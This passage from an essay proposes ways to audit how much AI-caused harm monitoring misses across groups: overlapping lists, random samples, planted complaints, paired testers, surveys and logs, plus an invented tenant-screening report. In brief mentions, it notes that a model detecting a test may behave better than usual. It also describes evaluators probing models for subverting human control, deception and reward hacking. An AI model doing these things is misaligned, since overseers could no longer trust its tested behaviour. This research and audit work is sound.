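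That result may be falsely reassuring. Suppose the second group suffered 200 harms, newspapers reported 30 of them, and both lists draw only on newspapers. If the first list picks up two thirds of the reported harms and the second picks up half, independently of each other, they will contain 20 and 15 incidents and share about 10. The formula then correctly estimates the 30 reported harms but leaves out the other 170. Together the lists contain about 25 distinct incidents, so their true coverage of the 200 harms is about 12.5%.

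The estimate can be far too low even if every harm has some chance of being on each list. Suppose 40 of the 200 harms are conspicuous and have a 50% chance of being on each list, while the other 160 have a 5% chance. On average, each list will contain 28 harms, and 10.4 will be on both. The formula gives about 75 harms instead of 200.

Editors can also copy incidents from other lists. Agarwal and Nene found that, by May 2024, 25 of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database were submissions from AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably share many of their sources. In the example with 20 and 15 incidents, suppose the second list's editors copied five of the 10 shared incidents from the first list and would not otherwise have found them. Without the copying, the second list would have 10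 incidents and share five. The estimated total would rise from 30 to 40, and estimated coverage would fall from 83% to 63%.

Matching the entries is difficult. Agarwal and Nene found only six types of information that both AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database recorded, such as the date and the company that deployed the system. The AI Incident Database recorded who was harmed but not the country, and AIAAIC did the reverse. An auditor would therefore have to read the underlying articles to make separate lists for each group. Matching errors change the estimate most when the lists are short. For example, overlooking two of the 10 matches would raise the estimated total from 30 to 37.5.

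An estimate based on the overlap between two news-based lists will usually understate the number of harms. It would be better to compare a news list with a list of lawsuits, though journalists read court filings too. Confidential settlements could cause the opposite error, because victims who settle may stop talking to reporters. The overlap would then be too small and the estimated total too high.

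Investigators have used this method where many victims were missing from every record. Peru's truth commission had reports of about 24,000 people killed or disappeared in the country's internal conflict, and used overlapping lists to estimate a total of about 69,000. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendón reanalysed the data and estimated 48,000. With three or more lists, as in Peru, analysts can test whether lists are related, but they still can't detect harms that had no chance of reaching any list.

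### Random samples of cases

An auditor can review a random sample of each group's cases instead of relying on lists of known incidents. If the sample contains no harms, the true rate may still be above zero. When the harm rate is p, the chance of finding no harms in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. If no harms are found, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate is therefore about 3/n. At that confidence level, finding no harms in 300 cases rules out a rate above 1 in 100, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases.

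The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the group unless the sample would include a large part of the group's cases. A group with 50,000 cases needs almost as large a sample as one with 50 million, but a sample of about 2,250 would be enough for a group with 5,000.

A single random sample of the whole population gives little information about small groups. If an auditor draws 3,000 cases and a group accounts for 2% of the population, only about 60 will come from that group. Finding no harms in those 60 rules out only harm rates above 5%. To rule out rates above 1 in 1,000 for every group, the auditor has to draw about 3,000 cases from each. With 20 groups and ten minutes per case, the review would take about 10,000 hours.

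If the sample does contain harms, the auditor can estimate coverage. Suppose a review of 3,000 of group B's cases finds nine harms, or 3 per 1,000. At that rate, B's 200,000 decisions would include 600 harms, and the six recorded would be 1% of them. Because nine is a small number, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 270 to 1,140, which would put coverage between 0.5% and 2.2%.

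Checking whether those nine harms are in the record would be much less informative. Probably none are, but finding none of the nine would be compatible with coverage as high as 28%.

Comparing harm rates in two groups can take more cases than ruling out a high rate in one. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 from group A would contain three harms on average. If the other group's sample contained nine, the difference could easily be due to chance.

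The results also depend on what the files contain. A screening report that lists a stranger's debts looks normal unless the reviewer checks whose debts they are. Reviewers may recognise harm more reliably in English than in other languages, as the automated graders described earlier did. A sample of applications leaves out people missing from the files, such as those who gave up before applying.

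The auditor should draw the sample only after the operator has made its decisions, so that the operator can't anticipate what will be checked, as can happen in air monitoring when sampling days are predictable. This works as long as the operator can't alter the files.

### Planted cases and paired testers

An auditor can also create a problem and see whether the monitor catches it. Suppose an auditor sends a company 200 realistic complaints in English and 200 equivalent ones in Hausa, and the company logs 180 of the English complaints and 120 of the Hausa ones. The logging rates are 90% and 60%, with margins of error of about 4 and 7 percentage points. The auditor wrote all the complaints, and so doesn't need to estimate how many there were.

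A planted complaint tests only what happens after somebody complains. If 5% of harmed Hausa speakers complain and the company logs 60% of their complaints, coverage is 3%. Even if the company logged every complaint, it would still miss 95% of the harms.

Paired testing compares how the same system treats two people, real or invented, who have similar qualifications but differ in one characteristic. The US housing department has used this method since the 1970s to study discrimination by landlords and estate agents. To test an AI system, an auditor might submit 500 pairs of job applications, with each pair differing only in whether the applicant's name suggests a particular ethnic group.

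Most pairs will get the same result, so the evidence comes from those that don't. Suppose that in 40 pairs only the applicant from the majority group gets an interview, and in 15 only the other applicant does. The difference is 25 out of 500 pairs, or 5 percentage points. If the system treated both groups alike, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 audits.

An auditor can measure one kind of harm by comparing how a company treats two applicants, and can then measure coverage by having both applicants complain. If the company investigates only one complaint, the auditor has found a gap in monitoring as well as in treatment.

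Some systems are hard to test this way. An invented applicant has no credit history or medical record, and creating one might require help from the agencies that hold the data. Fake complaints take up staff time that real victims need, and could distort the record if nobody removes them afterwards. An AI model that detects a test may behave better than usual. Auditors can plant only the problems they have thought of, so this method is unlikely to uncover a new kind of harm.

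### An independent second channel

Studies of air pollution found gaps in official records by comparing them with satellite readings, and studies of hospital safety did the same with automated searches of patient files. For AI, the most promising sources to compare with official records are surveys, court files and system logs.

A survey can reach people who never complained. Suppose an auditor surveys 2,000 members of a group about an automated benefits system, confirms that 40 of them suffered a harmful error, and finds two of those errors in the official record. Coverage is about 5%, though with so few cases it could be from under 1% to 17%.

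Confirming reported errors is essential when the harm is rare. If the true rate is 3 in 1,000, a survey of 2,000 people should find six victims. If 1% of the others mistakenly report an error, there will also be about 20 false reports. An auditor who counted all 26 would conclude that the official record missed far more harm than it did. A survey also misses errors that the victims don't know about.

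Court files contain better evidence because both sides can dispute the facts, but they cover only people who sued or were taken to court. Comparing the record with court files therefore measures how well the record covers people who reach a court, and probably overstates how well it covers those who can't.

System logs can reveal harms that no victim noticed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep records of how they built and configured an agent, which tools it used and what it did, and give these records to investigators on request. The records can include the model's written reasoning and browsing history, which public incident databases usually lack. The proposal is meant to explain known incidents, whereas a coverage audit would search a random sample of logs in which nobody had reported a problem.

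Logs may show that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer but not whether the user acted on it. They also seldom contain the user's ethnicity or income, though they do show the language of a conversation. For harms too private for people to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend combining surveys with data from the companies that provide the systems. This makes sense because surveys can cover what happened to people after the log ends.

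### A precedent in air monitoring

Federal regulations already require state and local air pollution agencies in the US to assess their monitoring networks every five years. They have to determine whether the network still serves its purposes, whether it needs new sites, and whether they can close old ones. They must also consider how well it covers areas with many susceptible people, such as children with asthma. Each year they publish a plan for the network, which the public can inspect for at least 30 days before it goes to the EPA.

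Other rules determine where some of the monitors go. Haskell-Craig and colleagues explain that the number of monitors an area needs depends on its population and its recent compliance with pollution limits. Some sites measure the worst pollution in an area, while others measure typical levels where many people live or pollution drifting in from elsewhere. In areas that need extra monitors, at least one must be in a community at high risk of poor air quality.

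An equivalent rule for AI could require a company to list the languages and groups of users that its monitoring covers, explain the gaps, and invite comments before it stops monitoring any of them. The rule could also require some checks where harm is most likely, as well as checks on typical users. A company with a fixed number of reviewers would have to do fewer of one kind of check to do more of the other, as air agencies do.

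The precedent also shows the limits of such reviews. Agencies assess their own networks, and requiring them to look for gaps doesn't guarantee that anyone will fill them. Only 612 of the 3,107 counties that Haskell-Craig and colleagues studied had a fine-particle monitor. Despite the regular assessments, the network missed pollution hotspots with 2.8 million residents, according to the estimate by Wang and colleagues described earlier.

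### Who could carry out the audits

Regulators are best placed to obtain the data, because they can compel companies and public agencies to provide it. Many AI systems that affect poor people belong to landlords, employers and welfare offices, which have little reason to invite outside auditors. But a regulator may lack technical staff, and a government that audits its own benefits system has a conflict of interest.

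Outside evaluators recently gained more access to two leading AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that the team's six members have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but can require it to remove information in certain categories, such as customer data.

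In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring. Their projects are narrower:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control, as described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
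- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. This description comes from OpenAI's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
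- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and correct training.

Neither company designed its programme to measure coverage by population, but the METR and Transluce projects at OpenAI are partly audits of coverage, because they test which kinds of misbehaviour the company's checks miss. The same evaluators could test whether the checks miss more in Yoruba than in English. They would need reviewers who knew the languages, and access to samples of ordinary users' conversations as well as to training runs and internal tests.

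They would also need the right to publish the figures. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is better than silent removal, but if a company removed the number of conversations in each language from a coverage report, nobody outside the company could check the estimates.

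Access to staff matters too, since support workers may know about complaints that never reached a database. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

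Community groups such as tenants' unions, legal aid offices and migrant associations have almost no access to company data, but they hear about problems that nobody has recorded. They can help auditors decide what counts as harm, write realistic test complaints and persuade people to answer surveys. Their case files aren't a random sample, because people come to them when something has gone wrong. A legal aid office could therefore prove that a monitor missed 50 cases but couldn't estimate how many it missed in total.

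The most workable arrangement is probably one in which a regulator requires the company to provide the data and draws the samples, independent evaluators review the samples, and community groups are paid to take part. If the company chose the auditor and the cases, it could steer the audit away from the groups it served worst.

### The risk of more surveillance

More monitoring can harm people whom the police or welfare agencies already watch closely. An auditor who searches migrants' conversations for dangerous chatbot advice might also find evidence that someone is working illegally. If the police can obtain the audit files, those users have good reason to want less monitoring.

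Even a well-meant check can create a disparity if it covers groups unequally. Suppose a company scans 10% of one group's conversations and 50% of another's, and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations it scans in both. It will wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 of the first group's harmless conversations and 5 in 1,000 of the second's. If a flag can lead to a suspended account, members of the second group will have their accounts wrongly suspended five times as often per conversation.

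Random samples also intrude more on the privacy of smaller groups, because a sample of the same size covers a larger share of their cases. Reviewing 3,000 cases means reading 0.3% of the files for a group with a million cases, but 30% for a group with 10,000.

These are reasons to design audits carefully, and in some settings to do without them. Auditors can monitor what a system does without building a file on each person it affects. Findings about an individual should lead only to help or correction for that person, and the law should bar their use in policing, immigration or benefit checks. Where nobody can guarantee such a bar, planted cases and invented applicants are safer because they don't expose real people's records. A voluntary survey run by an organisation people trust is another option.

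### Privacy and small groups

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them, and that information can be abused. The Dutch tax office used second nationality to select people for extra checks, so a welfare agency that records nationality to test for bias could also use it to discriminate. The EU's AI Act allows companies, in some circumstances and with safeguards, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. A sensible safeguard would be for the auditor to hold the group data and give the operator only totals.

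Totals can still identify people. If a report states that a system wrongly rejected three Kurdish-speaking applicants in a small town, neighbours may work out who they were. Statistical agencies often hide counts below a threshold such as 10, but in a coverage audit that rule would hide the smallest groups, which may be the ones the record already covers poorly. Combining counts from several years or towns would help. The report should also distinguish hidden counts from zeros, or readers may assume that the auditor found no harm.

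### Detection without a remedy

A more basic objection is that finding harm does not repair it. Robodebt continued for years after the press exposed it. If nobody has the power or the will to act on an audit, the money might do more good if spent on lawyers.

Victims who don't know about an error can't ask for a correction or seek legal help. Michigan's review of its fraud findings also covered people who had never protested. An audit should therefore be linked to a remedy from the start. The auditor can record how many of the harms found were corrected, and how quickly, for each group. If a company corrects 80% of the errors affecting one group and 50% of those affecting another, better detection alone won't close the gap.

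### A sample coverage report

The following one-page report is invented. It concerns software that screens tenants and sometimes attributes another person's debts to an applicant.

| Coverage report: automated tenant screening, 2027 | |
|---|---|
| Question | Among people whom the system screened in 2027, how many did it match to another person's record? |
| Monitor under audit | The operator's complaints desk |
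| Auditor | A university team chosen and paid by the housing regulator |
| Access | All screening reports. The auditor drew the samples after the end of the year |

Results by applicants' preferred language, with 95% ranges in brackets:

| | English | Spanish | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Random cases reviewed | 6,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong matches in those cases | 6 | 18 | 0 |
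| Wrong matches per 1,000 people | 1.0 (0.4–2.2) | 3.0 (1.8–4.7) | Under 1.0 |
| Estimated wrong matches in the year | 1,000 (370–2,200) | 600 (360–950) | Under 10 |
| Wrong matches recorded by the desk | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| Coverage | 10% (5–27%) | 1% (0.6–1.7%) | No estimate |
| Planted complaints recorded by the desk | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Recorded errors corrected within 30 days | 80 of 100 | 3 of 6 | None to correct |

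| Findings and action | |
|---|---|
| Main finding | Spanish-speaking applicants face about three times the error rate of English-speaking applicants, and the desk records a much smaller share of their errors. If it recorded Spanish complaints as reliably as English ones, coverage would still be below 2%, because most of the people affected never complain |
| Limits | The table omits 45,000 people whose preferred language is unknown. "Other languages" combines 14 languages, so the average could hide a problem in one of them. People who gave up before applying are not in the files |
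| Redactions | The operator requested none |
| Action | From March 2028, the operator will send all applicants their screening report in their preferred language before the landlord decides. It will also correct the 24 errors found in the samples and tell the landlords concerned |
| Next audit | Early 2029, with separate samples for the three largest of the other languages |
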